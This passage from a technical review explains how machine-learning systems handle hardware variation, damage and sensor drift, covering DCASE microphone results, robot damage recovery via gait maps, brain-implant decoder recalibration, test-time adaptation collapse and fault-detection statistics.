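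Rankings of pathology models do not carry over reliably from one study to another. CONCHv1.5 was among the most consistent models in Thiringer and colleagues' comparison. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* covers 14 diagnoses of sarcomas and similar tumours. In that study, CONCHv1.5's accuracy dropped noticeably when the training and test slides came from different scanners, while UNI-v2 stayed accurate. The two results are hard to compare directly, because the sarcoma result is for accuracy rather than agreement, and the sarcoma classifiers learned from only eight cases per diagnosis. A hospital choosing a model should still test the candidates on a few dozen of its own slides, scanned on each of its machines.

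### Microphones in the DCASE challenges

The same problem affected consumer devices before foundation models existed. *Smart Devices are Different* (Stisen et al., 2015) found that software that recognises activities from motion-sensor data often performed much worse across many phones than research results suggested, partly because the hardware varied. The *Heterogeneity Activity Recognition* dataset (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2015), intended for studying this problem, contains almost 44 million readings from different models of phone and watch.

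For microphones, the best evidence comes from DCASE, a yearly sound-recognition competition. One of its tasks is to identify the type of place, such as a park or a tram, from a short recording. *Acoustic scene classification in DCASE 2020 Challenge* (2020) describes an edition with many recording devices that were absent from training. The 2025 edition also supplied the name of each known device, so it tested models that can use this information. According to *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2025), clips last one second, there are ten types of place, and the model has to fit into 128 kilobytes so that it can run on a cheap chip.

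Four real devices recorded the same scenes in parallel: a high-quality recorder (A) and three consumer devices (B, C and D). The organisers simulated ten more devices, S1 to S10, by filtering recordings from A to imitate other microphones. The training data included recordings from A, B, C and S1 to S3.

The organisers' baseline trains a general model on data from all the training devices, then fine-tunes a copy for each. On the development data, the copies raised accuracy by 1.2 points on device A, 3.0 on B and 4.9 on C. On the three simulated devices, the change ranged from −0.1 to 1.5 points. Average accuracy rose only from 50.7% to 51.9%, because devices not seen in training have no copy and still use the general model.

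DCASE (2025) publishes the final scores for every device. The table groups them for the baseline and for the winning system, from Johannes Kepler University Linz. Each score is the percentage of clips classified correctly.

| Recording device | In training? | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high-quality recorder | yes | 64.8 | 70.6 |
| B and C, consumer devices | yes | 58.6 | 65.2 |
| D, consumer device | no | 47.5 | 47.5 |
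| S1 to S3, simulated | yes | 50.1 | 61.3 |
| S7 to S10, simulated | no | 49.4 | 58.3 |

The winner scored 64.1% on known devices and 56.2% on unknown ones, according to the official summary. The drop was much larger for real microphones than for simulated ones. The winner did only 3 points worse on unknown simulated devices than on known ones. On the unknown consumer device, it did almost 18 points worse than on the known consumer devices, and no better than the baseline.

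The winning team had filtered recordings during training to imitate additional microphones, much as the organisers had done to create the simulated devices. This may have prepared its model for other filtered recordings but not for a real device, which can also add noise and distortion. D is only one device and may be unusually difficult, but another team reached 53.0% on it, so the recordings contained more information than the winner's model extracted. A product tested only on simulated microphones will probably perform worse on real ones.

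Only one team gave its network the device's identity as an input instead of making separate copies. Its best entry scored 54.1% in development and 32.6% in the final test. Accuracy also fell sharply on known devices, which suggests the entry had some other fault, so the idea remains untested. DCASE (2026) has since replaced the task with one on heterogeneous audio.

### Replaceable touch sensors

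Touch sensors on robots wear out quickly because the sensing surface rubs against everything the robot handles. A new skin never responds exactly like the old one, even if it comes from the same mould. If every replacement required new demonstrations, touch sensing would be impractical for most robots.

*AnySkin* (2024) addresses the problem mainly through manufacturing. Its skin contains magnetised iron particles, and sensors beneath it measure how the magnetic field changes when something presses on the surface. A simplified production process and glue-free attachment make replacement skins behave more alike, which reduces the variation in h itself instead of making the policy tolerate it. Policies trained with one skin transferred to new ones without calibration or further training. The paper also compares AnySkin with ReSkin, an earlier magnetic skin, and DIGIT, which films the back of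 a soft gel with a small camera.

*DexSkin* (2025) tests calibration on a task in which a robot turns a pen. After swapping the sensors, the researchers ran the policy once with the raw readings and once with converted ones. The conversion turns each reading from the new sensor into a pressure, then into the reading that the original sensor would have given at that pressure. The policy needs no retraining, because its inputs are back on the scale it learned.

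In a comparison test with DIGIT sensors, the policy failed in all 20 trials after the gels were swapped (Wilson interval for its success rate 0% to 16%), although it still reached for the pen and often grasped it. Perhaps the policy could approach the pen using vision but needed touch to turn it.

The result improved considerably when the policy was given difference images, which software makes by subtracting the sensor's first image, taken before anything touches the gel, from every later one. In the scanner example, this would mean subtracting the reading for blank glass, which removes the offset of 0.1 but leaves the slope of 0.9 uncorrected. The method also fails if the gripper is already holding something when the first image is taken, because the subtraction then removes the signal of a real touch.

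### One policy for several robot bodies

Replacing the whole arm is a larger change, because the new arm may have a different number of joints. A shared action format avoids this problem by having the policy output the hand's movement in space, while each robot's own controller calculates the joint angles.

A given command must also move both robots in the same direction. If their coordinate frames differ by a known rotation, a technician can correct for it by rotating every command back, as Cui and colleagues did with their replayed demonstrations.

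*Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) builds such geometry into the policy. The researchers trained it on 1,000 simulated demonstrations of picking and placing with a UR5 arm, then switched to a Fanuc arm, moved the base, and changed how the hand's position was defined. Their policy kept a high success rate without further training, while policies with other action formats failed completely. After training on 50 demonstrations with the Fanuc arm, a policy that output ordinary hand movements also recovered, but one that output joint angles still performed worst.

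Language can also serve as a common format. In *LAP*, Zha (2026) trained a vision-language-action model to write its movements as ordinary text. These models are built from networks that already handle images and text, so they can produce this kind of output from the start of training. On several robots absent from training, LAP-3B succeeded in just over half of its attempts on average, about twice the rate of the best earlier models. These results are among the strongest for unseen robots, but the failure rate is still too high for factory use.

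Another approach is to give the network an input that identifies the robot. X-VLA, one of the models in the LIBERO tests, learns a short list of numbers, called a soft prompt, for each source of robot data and feeds it into the network along with the images. The prompt works like the device name in the scanner example. It lets one network control very different robots, but a new robot has no prompt until someone collects data with it.

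*Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) does the reverse and hides the body from the policy. A wrist camera always has the gripper in view, and a policy can come to depend on how the gripper looks, as X-VLA did in Hwang and colleagues' tests. *Cloak* uses the robot's known geometry to compute which part of the image the gripper covers, and masks that part in both training and use. It also varies the mask's shape during training so that the policy tolerates the outlines of other grippers.

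Their policy learned from a single dataset with one two-fingered gripper. It then worked without further training on another gripper, another arm and a five-fingered hand, and did as well as before on the original robot. Masking removes the change in appearance but not the change in mechanics. GR00T N1.7 was more sensitive to the gripper's mechanics, so it would probably gain less from masking.

Pooled data from many robots can also help a robot already in the training set. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, which learns to predict both the next video frames and the robot's actions. The researchers added videos from a different two-armed robot without its commands, so the model could learn from them how a task should look but not how to move. Average progress on nine tasks new to the main robot, an AgiBot, rose from 38.3% to 55.4%. With videos of people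 instead, average progress reached 54.3%, with a standard error of 10.4 points, so that gain could be partly chance.

LocoFormer has shown that one walking policy can control many unfamiliar bodies. Work on robot arms is less advanced, and the results depend heavily on how different the new hardware is. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, changing only the gripper made most attempts fail. Someone replacing an arm today should convert the commands to the new arm's frame, test the old policy on the tasks that matter, and set aside time to record some demonstrations on it.

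## Relearning and recalibrating after the hardware changes

A policy with memory can adjust its commands without changing its weights, but only in ways its training prepared it for. If the damage is too unfamiliar, the system has to learn on the damaged machine.

Suppose the whistling robot's lips tear at one corner and leak air, and nothing like this happened in training. The robot could search for a new behaviour by trying different lip and tongue positions and keeping whichever comes closest to the note. Or it could refit a model of its own mouth by whistling a few test notes and estimating the new size of the opening, then use the model to calculate the tongue position for every other note. If the lips are fine but the microphone now reads every pitch 5% high, the robot only has to re-align its input by dividing each reading by 1.05.

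Searching for a new behaviour does not require identifying the damage, but the result works for only one task. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) note in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* that search can cope poorly when the damaged robot behaves very differently from the simulated robot used to guide the search. Refitting a model handles larger changes but usually needs more data. The refitted model works for every task, as long as it can represent the damage. Re-alignment takes the least effort but does not help with a broken actuator.

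### Searching a map of gaits

The best-known search method comes from Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, which *Nature* published in 2015. Their robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers described each way of walking. With 21 possible values per number, there are about 10^47 gaits, far too many to search after an accident. Cully and colleagues therefore did most of the searching beforehand, on a simulation of the intact robot:

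1. The simulator runs 400 random gaits for five seconds each. It records how far the robot walks and what share of the time each foot spends on the ground.
2. The computer rounds each of the six shares to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. This sorts the gaits into 5⁶ = 15,625 types, and the map keeps only the fastest gait of each type.
3. The computer picks a gait from the map at random, gives each of its 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing, and simulates the result. The new gait enters the map if its type is still empty or if it beats the gait stored there.
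4. It repeats the third step until it has tried 40 million gaits, which took about two weeks on one computer.

The finished map held about 13,000 gaits. Some hardly use the left middle leg, for instance, and are the ones to try when that leg breaks.

After damage, the robot tests gaits from the map by Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding the best option in few trials when each trial is expensive. The next gait to test is the x that maximises

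μ(x) + κ·σ(x),

where μ(x) is the distance the robot should now cover with gait x, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ sets how much the search favours the unknown. At the start, μ(x) is simply the distance P(x) from the simulation. After one test, of a gait x₁, it becomes approximately

μ(x) = P(x) + k·(measured distance − P(x₁)).

The factor k measures how similar x is to the tested gait. With the published settings, k is 0.75 if one leg's share of ground contact differs by 0.25, and 0.06 if it differs by 1. Suppose the map predicts 1.6 metres for the best gait, but the damaged robot covers only 0.2. The prediction for a similar gait (k = 0.75) then drops from 1.55 metres to 0.50. The prediction for a very different gait (k = 0.06) drops only from 1.40 metres to 1.31, so the robot tries that kind next. One failed test thus rules out many similar gaits. The uncertainty term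 matters less, because with κ = 0.05 it adds at most 5 centimetres.

The search stops when the best measured distance reaches 90% of the highest prediction left in the map. For example, a gait that covers 1.05 metres ends the search once no remaining prediction exceeds about 1.17 metres. The search also stops after 20 tests, a limit the robot reached in only 2 of 240 experiments.

The table gives the median walking speed in metres per second. The standard gait is hand-designed and moves the legs in two groups of three.

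| Condition | Standard gait | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damaged conditions, the search took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. The standard gait is a weak comparison because it depends on all six legs. The damaged robot recovered 53% to 75% of the intact robot's speed, which was 0.32 metres per second.

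Cully and colleagues also tested an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, with 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints. It usually succeeded within 30 seconds and ten trials. Without the map, standard Bayesian optimisation run directly on the 36 numbers that controlled the walking robot found no working gait.

The method needs a reliable measurement of success, although it needs no diagnosis, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) points out. The walking robot estimated its speed with a depth camera. When the robot flipped over, the camera could report that it had moved several metres, so the software counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero. A user also had to choose how large a drop in performance should start the search.

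### Longer walks, layered maps and no simulator

Later work removed several of the original restrictions. The original search ignored where each attempt had left the robot, which matters when nobody is there to carry it back to the start. A successor, Reset-free Trial and Error, takes this into account. *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (2022) arranges behaviours in layers, so that the search can also change the secondary behaviours that make up larger movements. With this method, a real six-legged robot adapted to damage and got through a maze faster than with the comparison methods.

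The map can also be learned on a physical robot instead of in a simulator. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a four-legged Unitree A1 learn a repertoire of gaits from five hours of its own movement. The robot also learned to predict the results of its actions, so it could do most of its practice using those predictions. Grillotti and colleagues then disabled joints or whole legs and used Cully's search to choose among the gaits. This worked better than the alternatives in three of five real damage conditions and five of nine simulated ones.

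Each real-world result comes from only two runs. In simulation, a competing method with just eight near-optimal gaits did better when whole legs failed. Grillotti and colleagues attribute this to their use of one network to produce all the gaits, which makes many of them rely on the same legs. Losing one leg can therefore disable much of a large repertoire.

A robot that tests gaits only briefly can also pick the wrong one. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) describes a simulation study in which damaged six-legged robots ran gaits for twelve 0.75-second segments and then for three more seconds. A model trained on these records learned to predict which gaits keep working. After new damage, the robot briefly tested up to ten gaits, and the model used the results to choose one likely to keep working.

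Kim scored the chosen gait from 0 to 1 for speed, straightness, energy use and stability combined. Over 108 tasks, the new method scored 0.106 higher than a search modelled on Cully's and 0.086 higher than a robot that kept its old gait. The search modelled on Cully's therefore scored 0.02 lower than keeping the old gait, and it ended in very poor walking about 10 percentage points more often. Kim's version is not a faithful copy of the original method, and it had 24 gaits to choose from instead of 13,000. Even so, the result is a reason to compare any such search with leaving the robot alone.

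### Robots that model their own bodies

A self-model is a robot's learned prediction of how its body moves in response to commands. In 2006, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built an influential early robot with a self-model, which had four legs and was shaped like a starfish. According to *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013), when the robot's movements no longer match its self-model, it alternates between choosing a test movement and looking for the models that best predict the results so far. Once it has a good model, it uses it to work out a new gait. The robot found a new way to walk after losing a leg.

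How fast this works depends on the choice of test movement. The whistling robot, for example, can't tell wide lips from a swollen cavity by repeating one high note, but it can if it also whistles a low one. Bongard and colleagues' robot found such movements automatically by choosing those for which its candidate models predicted different results.

Lipson's group at Columbia University has since replaced hand-built body models with neural networks that learn from cameras. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes a system that detects damage when its model's error rises above the earlier level. The system then searches the model for the change that would explain what the cameras show, and updates the model from a few new observations. It needed five calibrated depth cameras.

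Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, used only one ordinary camera. An arm with four joints moved at random while the camera took 12,000 small pictures. For any point in space and any set of joint angles, their network predicts whether the arm occupies that point. The software turns these predictions into a silhouette, compares it with the real picture and corrects the network. To reach a target, the software adjusts the joint angles until the network predicts that the hand is there, without any formula for the arm's geometry.

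Hu and colleagues then swapped in a bent link and continued training with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new pictures. The predicted silhouette came to match the bent arm. They measured recovery by comparing pictures and didn't test the arm on a task, so it is unclear how accurately the retrained model could guide the hand. The method also assumes that the joint encoders are accurate. If an encoder slipped by 10 degrees, the network would probably learn the error as a change in the arm's shape.

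A walking robot has no fixed camera to watch it, so in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), the robot carries the camera. One network predicts the robot's next movement from images and commands, and another estimates from images alone how it has just moved. Damage to a leg makes the first network's predictions wrong but leaves the second network's estimates usable, so those estimates can be used to retrain the first network. The researchers replaced a hind leg with a damaged one, retrained the first network this way, and used it to make the robot walk forward again.

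### Refitting a soft wrist in a minute

Avtges and colleagues worked with actuators made of twisted plastic lattices, which lengthen when a motor turns them and wear out quickly. Six of these actuators form a soft wrist that senses forces by measuring how far it has bent. Cutting a strut in a lattice makes it less stiff, so the same force bends the wrist further and the old force estimates are wrong.

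They listed 54 places where a lattice could be cut or burned. With up to three injuries at a time, that makes 26,289 possible combinations, too many to test. But if each injury changes the stiffness independently, tests of single injuries cover most of what matters. They trained a network on such data and chose 30 representative kinds of damage. After a new injury, the network makes 30 force predictions, one for each kind, and the software finds the weights a₁ to a₃₀ that minimise

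Σ (measured force − Σᵢ aᵢ·predictionᵢ)².

This is ordinary least squares, which a laptop solves in seconds. Fitting the whole wrist took 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computing. In the final test, a robot arm used the wrist to follow a curved surface by touch. It kept contact for 85% of the path both before the damage and after adapting to one burned and one cut actuator, averaged over three runs. Without adaptation, it lost contact with the surface and never reached the end.

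Actuators need recalibration after repair as well as after damage. When Avtges and colleagues glued cut actuators back together, the stiffness was about 9% higher or lower than the original. The main practical obstacle is that recalibration requires known forces for comparison. The researchers used a separate force sensor, though lifting a known weight would also work.

### The robot face that learned its own lips

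Hu, Lin and colleagues built a real robot similar to the whistling one, described in *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* (2026). Its face has silicone lips and a ten-part mechanism for moving them. According to Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026), the robot learned to use the 26 motors in its face by making thousands of random expressions in front of a mirror. The journal article itself describes a camera filming the face.

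The robot learned from 20,000 frames, each paired with the motor commands that produced it. For each sentence the robot speaks, software first generates a video of its face saying it. A network reduces each frame to 16 numbers that describe the lip shape, and another network converts these into motor commands. On three test sentences, the average error between the intended and actual lip shapes was 0.012 to 0.014. Opening the jaw in time with the loudness of the voice, as many talking robots do, gave errors of 0.63 to 0.83. The robot still had difficulty with sounds that need closed or puckered lips, such as "B" and "W".

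The study reports no trials with damaged hardware, such as a failed motor or a torn lip, or with a replacement skin, although magnets make the skin easy to change. The published design probably would not compensate for such changes during speech, because the network that moves the lips receives its earlier commands and the intended lip shapes, but no current image of the face. It would keep sending a failed motor the same commands as before.

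The robot could probably relearn by making random faces again, which is how it first learned. A convincing test would be to disable one lip motor, measure the error, repeat the filming and training, and measure the error again. Some sounds would not recover with any amount of practice, such as a proper "B" if the damaged lips can no longer meet.

### Sensors that decay inside a patient

A brain implant lets a paralysed person control a computer by attempting to move or speak. Electrodes record the activity of nearby neurons, and a learned decoder turns it into cursor movements or words. The electrodes are hard to replace, so the decoder has to change when the signal deteriorates.

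In January 2024, Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received an implant with 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. Over the following weeks, some threads pulled back from the brain, leaving fewer working electrodes and slowing his cursor control. In May 2024 the company announced that it had made the recording software more sensitive to the combined signals of groups of neurons, improved the translation of those signals into cursor movement, and changed the user interface. His performance then rose above its original level. Losing electrodes lowers B(h), the best score the remaining signals allow. The recovery means the first decoder had been well short of that limit, though practice and the new interface may explain part of the gain.

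Signals also change while all the electrodes stay in place. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 73 sessions over five years from one participant in the BrainGate2 trial in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*. One of the two kinds of drift they distinguished is a change in neurons' overall activity, which pushes the cursor steadily in one direction. Within one to two weeks, this push typically reached 79% of the signal that the participant produced when trying hardest to move, enough to make control almost impossible. Subtracting the new average activity removes this push.

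Neurons may also change which direction of movement they respond to, and subtracting an average cannot correct that. In one example, an old decoder with updated averages explained none of the variation in the intended movement, while a newly trained one explained 53%.

The usual remedy is to have the user follow targets on a screen, so that each signal can be paired with the movement the user intended. This takes time and interrupts whatever the person was doing. Wilson and colleagues compared two ways of avoiding it. One transforms the new signals until their overall pattern matches the old one, then passes them to the old decoder. The other infers from the cursor's movements which target the user was probably heading for, then retrains the decoder as if that target were known, giving more weight to more certain inferences.

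Over short gaps, both methods reached about 90% of the performance of a decoder retrained with known targets, but over long gaps both failed. Wilson and colleagues therefore tried them in daily steps, each starting from the previous day's result. The table shows the average time to reach a target after 60 simulated days.

| Method | Seconds per target |
|---|---|
| Original decoder | 9.6 |
| Matching signals to the first day in one step | 8.6 |
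| Inferring targets in one step | 7.9 |
| Matching signals day by day | about 3 |
| Inferring targets day by day | 1.5 |
| Retraining with known targets | 1.5 |

Daily matching accumulates errors because each step aligns the signals with the imperfect result of the previous step. If every step were off by 5 degrees in a random direction, the total error after 60 steps would typically be about 5·√60 ≈ 39 degrees. Inferring the user's intended targets can undo earlier errors, because the user sees the cursor move off course and steers it back. Those corrections indicate the target even when the decoder is poor.

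The participant then used the target method for a month without labelled recalibration. The method consistently did better than signal matching or a fixed decoder with updated averages. By day 28, his neural activity had partly returned to its original pattern. The fixed decoder improved from 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 to 3.6 on day 28, which makes the last day an easier test than the two weeks before it.

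*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports on a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. He used a 256-electrode speech and cursor implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months. During that time he communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute and kept a full-time job.

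With the latest decoder, word accuracy reached 99.2% when he repeated sentences from a screen. Everyday conversation was harder, and he rated 53% of his sentences, which averaged about 11 words, as entirely correct straight away. If errors were independent across words, that would imply a word accuracy of roughly 94%. Most of those sentences came from earlier versions of the decoder, so the latest decoder's figure may be higher.

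Recalibration now takes little of the patient's time. For speech, he reads 0 to 20 prompted sentences a day, as he chooses. A new cursor decoder cut the time he needs to gain control each day from 2.0 minutes to 0.8, and total daily cursor calibration from about 17 minutes to 9. The speech decoder keeps training in the background on new sentences mixed with data from earlier days. His signals were also fairly stable, which may not be true of other patients.

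### Adapting a classifier without labels

Test-time adaptation changes a model's parameters or statistics during use, usually without labelled data. Image classifiers are the standard example. Many of them contain normalisation layers, which rescale each internal value x to

(x − m)/s,

where m and s are its average and spread in the training data. Suppose these are 10 and 2, and an ageing camera then reduces every value by 30%. A typical value is now 7, which the layer converts to −1.5 instead of 0. Replacing m and s with the average and spread of recent images, 7 and 1.4, restores the 0. This removes any constant gain or offset, much like the updated averages in the brain implant.

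The correction goes wrong when the mix of cases changes, as matching averages between hospitals does. If a sorting robot accepts only parts that score above the recent average, it will reject about half of a batch that contains only good parts.

A stronger method also changes some of the model's weights to make its predictions more confident. It minimises their entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which for two classes is

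H = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p),

where p is the probability the model gives to one of them. H is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model is certain. Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Tent, in 2021. It updates the normalisation statistics and adjusts only the scale and offset that follow each normalisation. The idea is that a good classifier is usually confident, so a loss of confidence suggests that the images have changed.

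Nothing in the formula depends on whether a prediction is correct. If the model computes p from a score s, as p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), reducing the entropy pushes the score in the direction of

s·p·(1 − p).

This has the same sign as s, so a positive score becomes more positive whether or not it should have been positive.

This adaptation can repair a model or ruin it, as a small example shows. Suppose a model gives good parts a score of 2 and faulty parts −2, with equal numbers of each and 0 as the dividing line. The adaptation changes only one number, b, which it adds to every score.

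- A camera fault raises all scores by 1.5, to 3.5 and −0.5. The pushes are 0.100 upwards and 0.118 downwards, so b falls. It keeps falling until the scores are back at 2 and −2.
- A slightly worse fault raises them by 1.7, to 3.7 and −0.3. The pushes are now 0.087 upwards and 0.073 downwards, so b rises. Soon the faulty parts also score above 0, and from then on both pushes point upwards.

In the second case, the model still classified every part correctly before it adapted. Afterwards, it accepted every part with growing confidence, and half of its answers were wrong. Researchers call this collapse. A working camera does not prevent collapse if the mix of parts is uneven. With nine good parts for every faulty one, b rises from the start until the model classifies every part as good.

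Collapse also happens in full-sized models. In 2023 Press and colleagues tested leading adaptation methods on long streams of images whose damage changed gradually. All but one method eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Resetting the model to its original weights at regular intervals worked at least as well as the best methods.

A model trained on inferences about a user's intended target also learns from its own guesses, yet it stayed accurate through 60 simulated days because the user's corrections add new information about what was right. Cully's robot gets such information by measuring its speed, and the soft wrist gets it from a known force. A classifier that adapts only by making itself more confident gets no such information, so its confidence cannot show that the adaptation worked.

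### Trials, wear and lost validation

Relearning on real hardware means trying actions that may fail. Grillotti and colleagues defined in advance which postures were safe and trained the robot to stay within them, but a person still had to bring it back whenever it left the test area. Kim's method stops searching when walking quality drops too far, but it does not guarantee that the robot stays upright. These precautions may be enough for a small robot on a laboratory floor, but a heavy arm beside a person needs limits on speed and force that relearning cannot change.

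Every trial also wears the machine. Avtges and colleagues note that soft actuators may last only hours or even minutes of continuous use, and that a partly broken system is more likely to degrade further while it slowly adapts. If the damage keeps growing, the first trials can be out of date before the last one ends. This favours methods that need eight trials or a minute of data over those that need thousands of pictures, even if the slower methods end up more accurate.

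For a machine that others rely on, the largest cost may be lost validation. All the testing before delivery applied to the old policy on the old hardware. If the relearned policy completes n trials without a failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below r only when

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r).

That takes 59 trials for a failure rate of 5% and 299 for 1%. At five seconds each, 299 trials take about 25 minutes, more than 20 times as long as the median search by Cully's robot. A search that stops after eight trials has found a promising gait, but the gait's reliability is still largely unknown.

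A gait map is a fixed list, so an engineer can check it in advance and remove any gait that swings a leg too fast or brings the body too close to the ground. These checks rely on a simulation of an intact robot, though, and a gait that is safe on six legs may not be safe on five. Methods that change a network's weights have no such list to inspect.

Card and colleagues' speech decoder sets aside about a third of the new sentences and keeps a retrained version only if it does better on them. Other systems could copy this check. It is weak early in the day, because a third of the first six sentences is only two. It also depends on knowing what the user meant to say, so the full retraining between sessions uses only prompted sentences and those he has confirmed as correct.

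## Detecting failed hardware and handing over control

A system must detect a problem before it can relearn, recalibrate or switch to a backup sensor. It must also detect when no remedy will work, so that it can stop or call a person before it does damage.

### A microphone that reads 3% high

Suppose the whistling robot's lips and tongue are in perfect order, but the clock in its audio circuit runs slow, so every pitch reads 3% high. The robot wants 1,490 Hz and moves its tongue until the microphone reads 1,490 Hz. The true pitch is then 1,490/1.03 ≈ 1,447 Hz, which is flat by

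12·log₂(1.03) ≈ 0.51 semitones.

The robot measures no error, however long it listens.

The robot's one clue is that it has ended up with a cavity of 2.97 cm³, when this note should need 2.8 cm³. But it would also need 2.97 cm³ if its lips opened 6% too wide, and in that case the note would be right. The clue shows that something has changed, but not whether the robot should correct it.

If a second microphone read 1,447 Hz, the robot could tell that the two readings differed but not which one was wrong. With a third microphone, it could use the majority reading, but this would fail if all three shared the slow clock and gave the same wrong pitch. A tuning fork would expose the error, because a microphone that measures a 440 Hz fork at 453 Hz is at fault.

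### Comparing a reading with its prediction

Few machines carry a tuning fork, so engineers usually compare readings with a prediction instead. A model of a joint, for example, predicts the next encoder reading from recent commands and readings. The difference between the actual reading y(t) and the predicted one ŷ(t) is the residual:

r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t).

The detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold. Suppose an encoder is read 50 times per second, its random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and the prediction is accurate. With a threshold of 1.5 degrees, noise alone triggers an alarm in 0.27% of readings, or about once every seven seconds. If the encoder slips by 0.5 degrees, only about 2% of readings exceed the threshold.

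Averaging helps with both problems but delays detection. The mean of 50 residuals has a typical error of 0.07 degrees. With a threshold of 0.35 degrees on that mean, the detector catches the slip within about a second in 98% of cases, and noise from healthy hardware triggers it about once in two weeks of continuous running.

These figures assume that successive errors are independent, which they seldom are in real sensors. Setting the threshold from recordings of healthy hardware is safer. In one method, conformal prediction, the engineer records 99 healthy runs, notes the largest residual in each, and uses the 95th smallest of these values as the threshold. A new healthy run then has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, provided that it resembles the recorded ones. The method doesn't limit the chance of missing a fault.

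A large residual also doesn't show which part has failed, because a weak motor can produce the same residual as an encoder with a low gain.

### Comparing sensors with each other

The car in the earlier example measured the distance to the next vehicle with a camera (typical error 1 metre) and a radar (2 metres). When both work, their readings typically differ by sqrt(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 metres, so a detector that flags a fault at three times that difference has a threshold of 6.7 metres. If the camera freezes while the gap closes at 10 metres per second, the disagreement takes about 0.67 seconds to reach the threshold. But the weighted average of the two readings becomes less accurate than the radar alone after only 0.22 seconds. So for almost half a second, the car would be better off using only the radar, but the disagreement is still too small to distinguish from ordinary noise.

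Sensors are best paired with sensors of a different kind, because different kinds seldom fail for the same reason. Two cameras facing a low sun, for example, will both produce washed-out images at the same time.

### Measuring how unusual an input is

Software can also judge a single image by how far it lies from the training images. Counting standard deviations for each property separately is not enough, because properties vary together. Suppose two cameras view the same room, and their brightness levels have a correlation of 0.9. If x₁ and x₂ are the deviations from average brightness, in standard deviations, then the Mahalanobis distance D takes the correlation ρ into account:

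D² = (x₁² − 2ρ·x₁·x₂ + x₂²)/(1 − ρ²).

If both cameras are one standard deviation brighter than usual, D is 1.0, which is ordinary. If one camera is brighter by that amount and the other is darker by the same amount, D is 4.5. Neither reading is unusual alone, but the combination suggests a fault in one of the cameras.

Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, applied this distance to image features from a robot's camera. They removed one kind of disturbance at a time, such as fog or blur, from the reference data and checked whether the distance detected it. The distance separated new disturbances from familiar frames with an average AUC of 0.88.

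A new tablecloth can make an image unusual but harmless, while a frozen image can be dangerous and still look normal. A rotated command frame does not change the first image at all.

### Using the model's own confidence

A model's confidence takes almost no extra computation to obtain, but it is a weak sign of faulty hardware. Training rewards correct answers on good images and may never teach the model to be unsure about bad ones. As the sorting example showed, a classifier that adapts without labels can even become more confident as it makes more errors.

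Engineers can train several copies of a model and treat disagreement between them as a warning, though copies trained on the same data may make the same mistake. Sobolewski and colleagues list other monitors for robot models. Some look for signs of failure in the policy's internal features, while others check whether its successive commands are consistent. A policy that plans to pass a cup on the left and then switches to the right is probably failing. This check might miss a frozen camera, because the same image tends to produce the same plan.

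### How many alarms are real

Suppose a car's sensors develop a dangerous fault on 1 trip in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of these faults but raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy trips. Over 100,000 trips, the detector catches 95 of the 100 faults and raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 healthy trips. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real.

In general, if a fraction p of trips has a fault, the detector catches a fraction d of the faults, and a fraction f of healthy trips causes a false alarm, the share of real alarms is

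p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

The table shows what happens when the engineer improves the detector.

| Detector | Faults caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Catches every fault | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| A tenth as many false alarms | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Two such detectors that must agree | 90 | 10 | 90% |

When faults are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms caused by real faults far more than catching the last few faults does. In the table, requiring two detectors to agree works well because their errors are independent, but it also doubles the number of missed faults. The benefit would be much smaller if both detectors relied on the same camera.

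This arithmetic makes the AUC of 0.88 look less impressive. If the scores of familiar and new frames followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of new disturbances would also flag about 49% of familiar frames. A threshold that flagged only 1% of familiar frames would catch about a quarter of new disturbances. Combining many frames would help, but less than it would if the noise in each frame were independent, because successive frames look alike.

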